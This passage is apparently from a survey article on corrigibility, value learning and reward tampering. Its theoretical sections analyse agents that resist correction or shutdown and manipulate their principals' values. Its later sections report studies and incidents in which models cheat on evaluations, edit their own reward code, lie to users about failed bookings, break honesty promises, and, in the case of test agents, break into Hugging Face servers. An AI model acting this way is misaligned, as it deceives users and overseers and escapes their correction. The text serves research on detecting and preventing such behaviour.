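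A designer could try to stop the agent from expecting to learn so much, but the article argues that this undermines the reason to defer. The agent defers because it thinks people's actions follow the true utility function, and if they do, it can learn the function by watching them. If people's actions reveal nothing because they are fairly good under every remaining candidate function, the agent can probably find an action that is better under all of them. If no observation could ever show which candidate is true, the agent maximizes the average of its candidates, which is a fixed utility function.

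To keep deferring, the agent would have to believe that its own conclusions will be wrong even after it has accounted for everything, including people's attempts to stop it. The article compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a traveller that whichever city he chooses will be the wrong one. It offers the comparison as a lead for research, not a solution.

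### Russell's reply

Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game* and founder of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, thinks the objection misreads the proposal. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an Astral Codex Ten blog post, relays his exchange with Yudkowsky. It describes an agent that considers only three goals for humanity: blue paperclips, red paperclips and yellow staples. The agent asks people for their favourite colour, hears "red", and covers the universe in red paperclips.

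Russell replies that an agent could become certain of such a goal only if its designers had given every other goal a prior probability of zero. With a broad prior, it would act cautiously, ask permission and go on observing. He sees no problem with observation that is guaranteed to be harmless. If observing carries any risk of harm, the original argument applies and the agent has a reason to ask first.

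He also argues that the agent does not need a perfect utility function. If it maximized a function that gave people at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than they would be through their own efforts. On this view, an agent that has learned right or nearly right values does not need to defer.

Yudkowsky answers that an agent stops gathering evidence when more evidence is no longer worth the time and resources it takes, which may happen long before the agent is certain. He expects that any learning rule anyone can now state would by then have settled on values far from human ones. He accepts that a perfect rule would produce an agent that does what people want, but says the agent would still not let people correct it, for example by adding a line of code that its designers had left out.

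The central question in the post is whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. That depends on the two things the designer supplies, the candidate utility functions and the likelihood. If the candidates include the true utility function and the likelihood is right, enough informative evidence will lead the agent to that function, and people lose little when the agent stops deferring to them. If either is wrong, the agent may stop deferring when people need to stop it.

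Russell's figure of 99.9% does not settle the dispute, because it measures the error by how much utility people lose. A utility function can be almost right as a description and still lead to a terrible outcome. The rule in Soares's example fits every rated outcome, but following it might fill the world with smiling dolls.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that people may lose control even to an agent with the right welfare goal. If the agent considers its goal settled and does not expect human overrides to correct its mistakes, it can achieve that goal better when people are less likely to override it. It would not harm the population whose welfare it values, but it could manipulate the few people who can override it. If it adds up everyone's welfare, and 1,000 overseers serve a population of 8 billion, any welfare the overseers lose is weighed against the welfare of eight million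 times as many people.

Clark accepts that the incentive to resist correction reverses for an agent that is uncertain of its goal, provided the human is rational and the agent's beliefs are well calibrated. The argument also fails for an agent that expects oversight to catch its errors. It is disputed whether real systems ever treat their goals as settled. But if people value being in control for its own sake, a set of candidate utility functions that score only their welfare does not contain the true one.

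### When the agent's model of people is wrong

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives an order each round and decides whether to follow it. The human's utility is a weighted sum of features of each action. The robot knows the features and infers the weights from the orders. Most of the simulations had ten features and ten possible actions.

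With a correct model, a robot that acts on the best estimate of the weights does at least as well as one that follows every order, and better if the human sometimes makes mistakes. The simulated robot obeyed less often as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were right. Yudkowsky describes the same loss of deference, but here it benefits the human.

A robot whose model left out features the human cared about obeyed less than it should have, and it could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Suppose the robot knows of two features, and three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on them. No weighting of the two features makes the middle action better than both of the others. If the human orders the middle action because of a third feature, the robot will treat the order as a mistake, however often the human repeats it.

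Irrelevant extra features instead made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than one that followed every order. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" also suggests a way for the robot to notice that its model is missing features. A robot that adopts whichever weights make the human's orders so far most probable should follow almost any first order, because some set of weights will usually explain it. If the robot is inclined to disobey at the start, its model is probably incomplete, and it can go back to obeying. Another advantage of this method is that the robot chooses the same actions even if it misjudges how rational the human is.

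An error in the utility function can stop a robot's uncertainty from keeping it open to correction. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey describes a robot that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One time in ten, a programming error gives the robot $2 + 52\theta$ instead. The risky action then seems to be worth 2 or 54, so the robot takes it whatever it believes about $\theta$ and whatever the human orders. In 5% of all cases, the robot has this error and $\theta$ is 1, so the true utility is −50. These cases make the robot harmful on average.

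A shutdown button does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot still expects to gain by carrying on. If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to stop on command, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it ignores the order. This is worth 0.9 on average, but the problem returns if the robot can find a route that avoids the button.

The theorems about deference assume that the robot's probabilities are correct, so they do not cover a robot whose probabilities are wrong. Carey concludes that a shutdown command should depend on one small module that programmers can verify, so that it works even when the rest of the code is wrong.

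A human's action may not reveal enough about the true utility function, even if that function is among the robot's candidates and the human makes almost no mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses a robot that assumes people act as though no one were learning from them. Suppose the robot starts with two equally likely goals. The human then takes an action that is the single best one under the true goal but one of three equally good ones under the other. The robot's probability for the true goal rises to 0.75, and it would rise no further even if the human were perfectly rational. If the action were equally likely under both goals, the robot would learn nothing from it. The paper treats this limit on what the robot can learn as a source of incorrigibility, and studies robots and humans that each take account of how the other reasons.

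### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference a goal in its own right, so that deference no longer depends on the agent being uncertain. He first proves that no single reward signal can make an agent fully correctable in every environment that contains certain hazards. These include an action that permanently replaces the agent's rewards with a higher constant, and catastrophes that the reward function scores as positive. He then replaces the single learned utility with five separate, weighted utilities.

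The weights in this table are illustrative. They meet his conditions when the task utility lies between −10 and 10 and any irreversible action incurs an impact penalty of 1.

| What the utility function scores | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the human instead of acting or shutting itself off | −1 to 1 | 43 |
| Keeping the off switch working | −1 to 0 | 23 |
| Making only true statements | −1 to 1 | 22 |
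| Avoiding actions with large or irreversible effects | −1 to 0 | 21 |
| Doing the task | −10 to 10 | 1 |

In the earlier example, the robot is certain that $U$ is +10, and the human errs 40% of the time. Acting at once is worth 10 for the task and −43 for failing to wait, a total of −33. Waiting is worth only 6 for the task but adds 43, for a total of 49. So the robot waits, even though it is sure the human can only make things worse. Learning more about $U$ does not change this, because the task can never outweigh the other four utilities.

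Nayebi proves that the best policy in a single round always waits, leaves the off switch working and tells the truth. He extends the result to longer interactions and to agents that create other agents. The guarantee holds whatever the agent and the human each know, so the odd effects that Garber and colleagues found do not arise. In their file-deletion example, such an agent would always wait. The average payoff would fall from 1.75 to 1 if the agent could not describe the code, but would rise to 2 if it told the human which type of code it had.

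An agent that always waits leaves every decision to the human, even when the human decides badly. Nayebi proves that a correctable agent can still do harm on average. To show that his design benefits people, he has to assume that the human switches the agent off whenever that is the better choice, and that shutting it down is not harmful on average. A human who errs 40% of the time does not meet the first assumption.

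The designer also has to specify or train all five utility functions. Nayebi bounds the chance of a violation in a single round if those functions are slightly wrong. If $\epsilon_m$ is the largest error in the agent's weighted total and $\epsilon_c$ is how far its policy falls short of the best one, the chance is at most $C(\epsilon_c + 4\epsilon_m)$, where $C$ depends on the gaps between the weights. For the weights in the table, $C$ is about 2.3, so if $\epsilon_c + 4\epsilon_m$ were 0.03, the bound would be about 7%. Multiplying every weight by ten would not lower the bound, because it would also multiply the errors in the total by ten.

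The error has to be small for every possible history, including those unlike anything in training. A learned function that failed to recognize some unusual way of bypassing the human could break this condition and still score well in ordinary tests. Nayebi describes the remaining difficulty as the usual machine-learning problem of covering enough cases in the data. He also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever violate the safety conditions, though an auditor can efficiently check for violations over a limited number of steps.

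## Allowing for a principal whose values change

Most of the designs so far treat the principal's utility function as hidden but fixed. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the human's parameter never changes, and Everitt and colleagues limit their analysis to a single intended task. But people's values can change, and an agent that works with someone for years may help change them.

Suppose an assistant plans a woman's evenings. She now values a quiet evening at 6 and a busy one at 2. If her tastes changed, she would value quiet at 1 and bustle at 10. (These numbers, and the others about her evenings, are illustrative.)

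### A change of mind that looks like error

Suppose the assistant gives these two sets of values equal prior probability, assumes that the woman holds one of them and will never change, and treats her as noisily rational. Under the exponential rule described earlier, someone with the first set chooses a busy evening 1.8% of the time, and someone with the second set almost always does. She chooses 20 quiet evenings, then her values change and she chooses only busy ones. Each quiet choice multiplied the odds in favour of the first set by about 8,000, but each busy choice divides them by only about 56. The assistant therefore treats her busy evenings as mistakes until she has chosen 45 in a row, when the second set becomes more likely.

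The assistant makes this mistake because its pool has no candidate under which she prefers quiet at first and bustle later. If it allowed a 1% chance each evening that her values had switched to the second set, it would be 97% sure of the change after two busy choices.

Some methods treat a change in preferences as a bias and try to recover one true utility function from the inconsistent feedback. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, doubt that such a function exists. Even if it does, recovering it would take a full account of how people's feedback departs from what they want, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an agent cannot learn this from behaviour alone.

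An assistant that does allow for change then has to decide which of the woman's values to serve, and it may be able to influence which ones she has.

### An agent that can cause the change

Suppose the assistant is planning ten evenings for its principal. Her values will stay the same if every evening is quiet, but one busy evening would change them permanently.

| Plan | Total by her initial values | Total by her final values | Total by her values at the start of each evening |
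|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quiet evenings | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Ten busy evenings | 20 | 100 | 92 |

An assistant that maximizes the total score, judged by her final values, takes her out every night, and by the end she approves. An assistant that scores each evening by her values at the time does the same if it is planning at least three evenings, because it loses 4 on the first busy evening and gains 4 on each later one.

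An assistant that uses her initial values doesn't try to change her tastes. But suppose a new friend leads her to prefer busy evenings after the third night. The assistant keeps planning quiet ones for the remaining seven, though each is worth only 1 to her and a busy one would be worth 10. It may know that she has changed, but its goal refers only to what she valued at the start. If she could refuse its plans, it would have a reason to talk her out of her new tastes.

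### Eight ways to choose whose values count

Carroll and colleagues model such cases as a "dynamic reward Markov decision process". At each step $t$, the world is in a state $s_t$ and the person is in a cognitive state $\theta_t$, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's action $a_t$ can affect both, according to the probabilities

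$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own utility function, $R_\theta$, which can score any step, including steps at which the person is in a different cognitive state. The problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by all the utility functions the person could come to have. The designer then has to choose an objective that determines which of these functions count. Making $\theta$ part of the world's state doesn't avoid this choice, because the most natural way to do it scores each step by the person's values at the time, which is only one of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

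| Objective | Values that score each step | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at that step | The agent can gain by giving her values that are easier to satisfy |
| Final | Those she has at the end | The agent can ignore all her earlier objections |
| Initial | Those she has at the start | The agent may lock in her first values or make her miserable by her later ones |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had at that step if the agent had done nothing, weighted by probability | The agent cannot help her values improve beyond that course, and may still influence them |
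| Constrained real-time | Those she has at that step, but the agent must leave the course of her values as it would have been without it | The agent may be unable to do anything useful |
| Myopic | Those she has now, looking one step ahead | The agent is less capable and misses delayed harm |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to know which set is correct, and the agent may still lead her away from it |
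| ParetoUD | All the sets she could come to have, none of which may rate the policy below inaction | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

Their main example is Bob, whom an agent can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. At first, he values being left alone at 10 per step and being shown the content at −100. After the change, he values the content at 100 and being left alone at −100. With three steps to plan, a real-time agent scores 100 by showing him the content every time and 30 by leaving him alone. An agent that uses his final values shows him the content even with only one step to plan.

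Carroll and colleagues prove the real-time result more generally, for a class of predictable environments in which the agent can change a person's values once, permanently. In these environments, a real-time agent that plans far enough ahead will make the change if it can then obtain a higher average utility than it could without the change.

Shortening an agent's planning horizon doesn't reliably help. A recommender system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait, because users click on it now and only later lose trust in the recommendations. A system that plans further ahead can take that loss into account, but it can also influence users in ways that take longer to work.

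Using the person's initial values can fail in a less obvious way. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An agent that uses his initial values urges him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, even though his new values score each step at −10. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective gives an incentive for influence if every best policy under it makes the person's values develop differently than they would have if the agent had done nothing. This definition is broader than Everitt and colleagues' definition of an instrumental goal, because the agent need not seek the change. Here the change in the man's values is a side effect of pursuing his ambition.

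Allowing for natural shifts may not help the woman who changed her mind because of a friend. The formula weights each set of values by how probable it would be if the assistant did nothing, regardless of what she actually comes to want. Suppose there was a 30% chance that she would prefer bustle by the fourth evening. A quiet fourth evening then scores 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5 and a busy one scores 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4, so the assistant plans a quiet evening even if she has changed.

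ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The agent considers only policies that score at least as high as inaction under every reachable set of values. Among these, it picks one that no other policy beats under some values without doing worse under others. If inaction means ten quiet evenings, each busy evening scores 4 less than a quiet one under the woman's old values, so the assistant can never plan one, even after she has abandoned those values.

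Carroll and colleagues also compare the objectives with existing systems, using simplifying assumptions. They think the real-time objective best describes recommender systems that learn from clicks by trial and error. Standard chatbot training on human ratings is closer to the final objective, because people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

The examples are small and invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the agent knows all the person's possible utility functions and how they change. In practice it would have to learn both, which makes the problem harder.

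### Legitimate and induced changes

An agent can in principle use its model to determine whether it caused a change in its principal's values, if the designer can say what would have happened had the agent done nothing. This does not determine whether the change was legitimate. A therapist or a teacher may cause changes that a person has good reason to welcome, while an addiction can develop without any agent's help.

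Even the causal question needs a baseline of inaction, and it isn't obvious what inaction means for an assistant that already runs someone's diary. It could mean leaving her evenings blank, or repeating whatever she did before the assistant arrived. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice.

Legitimacy is harder still, because two cases can be mathematically identical yet seem to require opposite actions. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired on her couch, and an AI personal trainer that can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she values being left alone at 10 and being nudged at −100. Once energized, she values being nudged at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's case has the same values and the same probabilities of moving between cognitive states, so an objective that uses only these numbers must recommend the same policy for both. If the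 trainer ought to nudge Diana and the other agent ought to leave Bob alone, no such objective is right in both cases.

One could object that the model omits the facts that distinguish the two, such as whether the agent deceived anyone. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument partly depends on this omission, but doubt that designers could list every relevant fact and obtain it from people. Even with such facts in the model, a designer would still have to decide which of them make a change legitimate.

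Asking the person doesn't settle the matter either. Bob at first wants the agent never to show him conspiracy content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Once he becomes one, he wants it always to show him that content, even if he loses interest. And a person's latest wishes don't always deserve priority. Carroll and colleagues imagine a user with health problems who tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, then asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order some. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of which value changes count.

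### Changing the learning process while the agent runs

Armstrong and colleagues warned that if a designer leaves these judgements to people, who adjust the learning process as cases arise, the process will almost certainly be riggable. Its result depends on people's later decisions, and an agent that deals with those people can usually affect what they decide.

Suppose the woman can tell the assistant at any time which set of values to use, and it scores all ten evenings by her last instruction. The assistant can then choose its own utility function by choosing how she spends the first evening. If it takes her out, she will tell it to use the new values and it can score 100, but if it keeps her at home, she will tell it to use the old ones and it can score 60.

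The designer could prevent this with an uninfluenceable learning process, which only uncovers fixed facts. For example, the assistant could be required to serve the values the woman held on 1 January, or those she would have held on each date if nobody had switched it on. The second rule lets the values it serves change over time. But the designer has to choose either rule in advance, and so fixes the learning process instead of the values.

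A frozen process gives the assistant a reason to resist people who want to correct it. Suppose the assistant serves the woman's January values, her friend wins her over after the third evening, and the designers want to switch the assistant to her current values. Under its present rule, the seven remaining evenings are worth 42 if it keeps that rule and 14 if it accepts the new one and plans busy evenings, so it would give up as much as 28 to stop the designers. Composite utility functions gave value-learning agents the same reason to protect their learning process.

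Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent has an uninfluenceable learning process but plans as if that process will never change. The assistant then expects 42 from the remaining evenings whether or not the designers are about to replace its rule, so it gains nothing by stopping or encouraging them. If the learning process causes problems, people can replace it with one that always returns the present utility function. The agent then behaves like the TI-ignoring agent in the grid of rocks and diamonds, which had no reason to avoid correction.

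The agent can still prepare for what it may learn under its current rule. If that rule is to follow the values the woman would have had without the agent, and she might have come to like bustle, the agent can book one evening at a time instead of all ten. But it doesn't prepare for a change to the rule itself. An assistant that serves her January values might pay for ten quiet evenings in advance the day before the designers replace the rule.

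Everitt and colleagues describe this design in one paragraph and do not prove a separate claim about it. They argue that it is safe for the same reason a TI-ignoring agent is, so it needs similar assumptions, for example that the learning process is private to the agent. The agent also has no reason to maintain whatever people use to change its learning process.

The compromise removes the agent's incentive to influence decisions about the learning process, but the agent may still influence them as a side effect of its other work. The compromise also depends on the process being uninfluenceable. If the current rule scored each evening by the woman's values at the time, the assistant would still take her out to change them. Someone must also decide who may replace the rule, and whether to trust a request from a person whose values the agent has already changed.

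### When an agent would refine its own values

In all these cases, the agent responds to changes in someone else's values. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, ask when a rational agent, whether a person, an institution or an AI, should stop to refine its own. In their model, the agent has been treating some action $A$ as a single option, and refines it by distinguishing two versions. Before it does so, it doesn't know what utilities, $u_1$ and $u_2$, it will assign to them. Their main condition, the refinement reflection principle, is

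$$U_0(A) = E[q\,u_1 + (1-q)\,u_2]$$

Here $U_0(A)$ is the present utility of $A$, and $q$ is the probability that $A$ would take the first version. As with Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics, the agent may expect a change, but not in a particular direction.

Suppose the woman values a quiet evening at 6 because she has never distinguished reading at home from walking with a friend. She thinks one is worth 9 and the other 3 but doesn't know which, and without reflecting she is equally likely to do either. If she reflects, she finds out which is better and chooses it, so her expected value rises from 6 to 9. London and Mohseni prove that refining the best available action has a strictly positive expected value if the refinement satisfies the reflection principle, doesn't itself reduce utility, and might reveal a difference between the versions. The action's average value doesn't rise,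 but the agent gains because it can now choose the better version.

Refining a worse option may gain nothing. If the woman divided busy evenings, which she values at 2, into kinds worth 3 and 1, she would still stay at home.

If each refinement brings a fixed loss and the expected gains shrink towards zero, the agent should keep refining as long as the next expected gain is at least as large as the loss. With expected gains of 3, 1.5 and 0.75 and a loss of 1 per refinement, it should refine twice, for an expected net gain of 2.5.

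These results give an agent a reason to welcome only some changes of values. London and Mohseni restrict them to changes that make the agent's existing commitments more precise, and exclude experiences that transform its preferences. If the woman foresees that a party would lower her value for quiet from 6 to 1, the reflection principle fails and the theorem doesn't apply. The same is true if she expects someone to steer her reflection towards a particular answer. An agent could therefore want to refine its values and still resist having them replaced.

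Refinement can sometimes remove a conflict between values. London and Mohseni consider an agent that cannot decide how to weigh compassion against honesty. If the agent thinks one version of an action might be best by both values, refinement might reveal such a version, in which case the agent will not need to weigh them.

The same reasoning can apply to a person's earlier and later values. Suppose half of busy evenings are concerts and half are parties. Under the woman's old values, a concert scores 7 and a party −3, and under her new values they score 11 and 9, so the averages for a busy evening are still 2 and 10. A concert is better than a quiet evening under both sets of values, so the assistant can book one without deciding which set counts, and even ParetoUD would allow it.

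## Checking trained AI systems for tampering with their feedback

The agents Dewey defined in 2011 choose each action by calculating an expected utility, but today's language models don't. A developer first trains a neural network to predict text. In the usual next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare the network's responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Training then adjusts the first network so that the reward model scores its responses highly. The finished system contains no explicit pool of candidate utility functions and no learning process $P_2$ that an auditor could read. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, add that RLHF doesn't encourage a model to stay uncertain about what a user wants, because it rewards single responses that people rate highly.

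The theorems about value-learning agents therefore don't apply directly to such a model, and experiments on it can't confirm or refute them. The experiments can show whether training on imperfect feedback produces the dangerous behaviour described in the theory.

Suppose the sandwich drone earns a point whenever its photograph shows a sandwich wrapper on the doorstep. Delivering empty wrappers would be gaming a flawed measure, since the camera and the scoring would still work as designed. Taping a picture over the lens would be tampering with the measure. If the points came from customers' ratings instead, the drone could influence the people who give feedback by flattering or misleading them. Everitt and colleagues' definition of reward tampering covers the taped lens and the misled customers but not the empty wrappers.

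### Gaming a flawed measure

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits small gridworlds in which an agent sees one score while a hidden score measures how safely it behaves. Training language model agents on the visible score reliably raised it, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. The paper attributes this gap to optimizing a proxy with a capable model, and suggests that the standard ways to improve exploration and to identify which actions earned the reward may not close it.

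Gaming also distorts tests of what a model can do. In June, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model obtained hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, which counts as gaming because the scoring itself still worked as designed.

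| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do, and discarding it leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats.

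One way to try to prevent gaming is to teach a model not to do it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution of five rules, including never to game an evaluation. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. They measured the effect on other coding tasks, whose tests contradict the instructions so that a model can pass only by cheating.

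Without the constitution, this training raised the model's cheating rate on one set of these tasks from 3% to 38%. Models that had learned the constitution also learned to cheat, even when Khursheed and colleagues kept rewarding them for following it. Giving a reason for the rules made little difference. On written tasks with openly flawed scoring, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful", the models that had learned the constitution still cheated less than the original model did after the same training.

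A value-learning agent with a strong prior against cheating could treat a reward for cheating as a sign of faulty feedback. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, including behaviour that breaks a rule the model learned earlier.

Learning to cheat on code can also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, or cheating for reward, in the company's production training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that training on overt cheating increases misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those used in training. Developers can partly reduce this effect by wording the training prompts so that cheating no longer violates the instructions. However, Khursheed and colleagues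 cite Jose and Stastny (2026), who found that documents presenting cheating as acceptable did not prevent the wider misbehaviour once a model had learned to cheat.

### Tampering with the measure

In most simulated environments, an agent cannot tamper with its reward because nothing in the simulated world can affect the channel that delivers it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removed that protection. In its three-dimensional world, built at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, the distance between two blocks encodes the agent's feedback, and the agent can push or throw the blocks like any other object. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, while moving the other falsifies all later readings. The simulator records the true reward separately to evaluate the agent. Kumar and colleagues proposed the platform as a unit test, a basic check that designers could run before using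 an agent where tampering is possible.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used REALab to test a training method that resembles Everitt and Hutter's decoupled data. A supervisor scores how good an action would be, including its later consequences, so the agent only has to maximize its next score. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It performs one and asks the supervisor to score the other, and the score changes only the probability of the action that was scored.

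Suppose the supervisor scores gathering apples at 1 and moving the blocks at 0, but moving the blocks adds 10 to any score the agent receives. The agent currently does each half the time. An ordinary learner receives 1 for gathering and 10 for moving the blocks, so it learns to move the blocks. With decoupled approval, questions about gathering return 1 half the time and 11 the other half, an average of 6, while questions about moving the blocks return 0 or 10, an average of 5. Gathering therefore averages 1 point more, the same lead it would have without tampering.

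Uesato and colleagues prove this for policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Let $k$ be the action the agent asks about in state $s$, $\delta(s,k)$ its true score, $c$ the amount that tampering adds, and $\pi_\theta$ the policy with parameters $\theta$. The expected change to the policy is proportional to

$$E[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] = E[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] + E[c]\;E[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)]$$

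The probabilities always sum to one, so the last factor is zero and the tampering has no effect on average. The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount whatever the agent asks about. If it raised only the scores for tampering, the agent could still learn to tamper.

In the main experiment, agents gathered small apples worth 1 each, then unlocked a room with a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

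| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary learner with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learner with protected rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

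The agent with protected rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% was presumably accidental. Most of the improvement over the ordinary learner came with the switch to approval and one-step planning. Agents trained this way without decoupling didn't go looking for the blocks but tampered when they came across them. Decoupling reduced the remaining tampering by at least half.

The supervisor in this experiment was a network trained on protected rewards, so it could judge an action's long-term value far better than most human supervisors could. Uesato and colleagues trained only two copies of most agents. They also acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption break the assumption behind their proof.

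Denison and colleagues (2024) found that some language models that had learned milder misbehaviour, such as sycophancy, went on to tamper with their own reward by editing the code that computed it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that this happened very rarely, and only after a carefully crafted sequence of training tasks.

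*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines agents that rewrite their own harness, the code that surrounds a model and lets it act. Later versions inherit each change, so a tampered component can persist and its effects can compound. The paper therefore audits the successive changes to the code, while earlier benchmarks checked only whether an agent cheated on a given task.

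In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents mainly sought to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The testers had mistakenly given many of the agents impossible tasks, and these agents were looking for a general way to make the scorer pass their work. This makes the incident a case of tampering with the measure.

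Wijk and colleagues also found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsehoods, all small in scale. Dewey's claim about sensor tampering offers no protection if the agent can falsify its history.

### Influencing the people who give feedback

Williams and colleagues tested whether training on users' ratings teaches a model to manipulate users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation with a thumbs up or down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model to make highly rated behaviour more likely, then used the updated model in the next round. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, political questions, and advice about whether to do something harmful.

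Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs down when the model admitted the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. The users' feedback had the same weakness as that of Soares's operator, who approved of abandoning a friend because of a false report.

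In the conversations about personal problems, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users susceptible, meaning they would reward a model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in these users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It distinguished the two groups by cues in their background descriptions, and the effect persisted when those descriptions no longer called susceptible users gullible.

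Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking conversations the trained model switched from lying to subtler attempts to discourage the user from booking.

The experiment involved no real users, and Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated feedback isn't representative of users generally. They argue that a small minority of users who rate this way would be enough to produce the harmful behaviour. Carroll and colleagues' theorem about changing a person's values concerns agents that plan far ahead, and this experiment barely tests it because most of the training covered only one or two exchanges per conversation. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable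 and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

### Whether trained systems pursue reward

None of these findings shows that a trained system has reward as its goal. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning needn't produce such a system. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and this doesn't require the network to represent reward or have it as a goal. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose to get the reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without getting the reward. For example, an agent trained to fetch pizza would have to prefer the reward signal to the pizza to meet this definition.

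If Turner is right, arguments about reward maximizers, such as Dewey's and Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's, may not describe the systems that developers train. A note added to Turner's essay in 2023 limits its claim to policy gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, records the writer Gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

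Evidence of gaming doesn't settle the dispute, because a model that hard-codes test answers may be seeking reward or repeating a habit that earned reward in training. Good behaviour doesn't settle it either. When the grader approves of what the developer intends, a model that pursues the grader's approval acts just like one that pursues the developer's intentions.

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents, which described graders with opposite preferences. If the copies behave differently, the model's beliefs about the grader affect what it does. The researchers did not state the grader's preferences in the prompt because the model might have disbelieved them or recognized a test.

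They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
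|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

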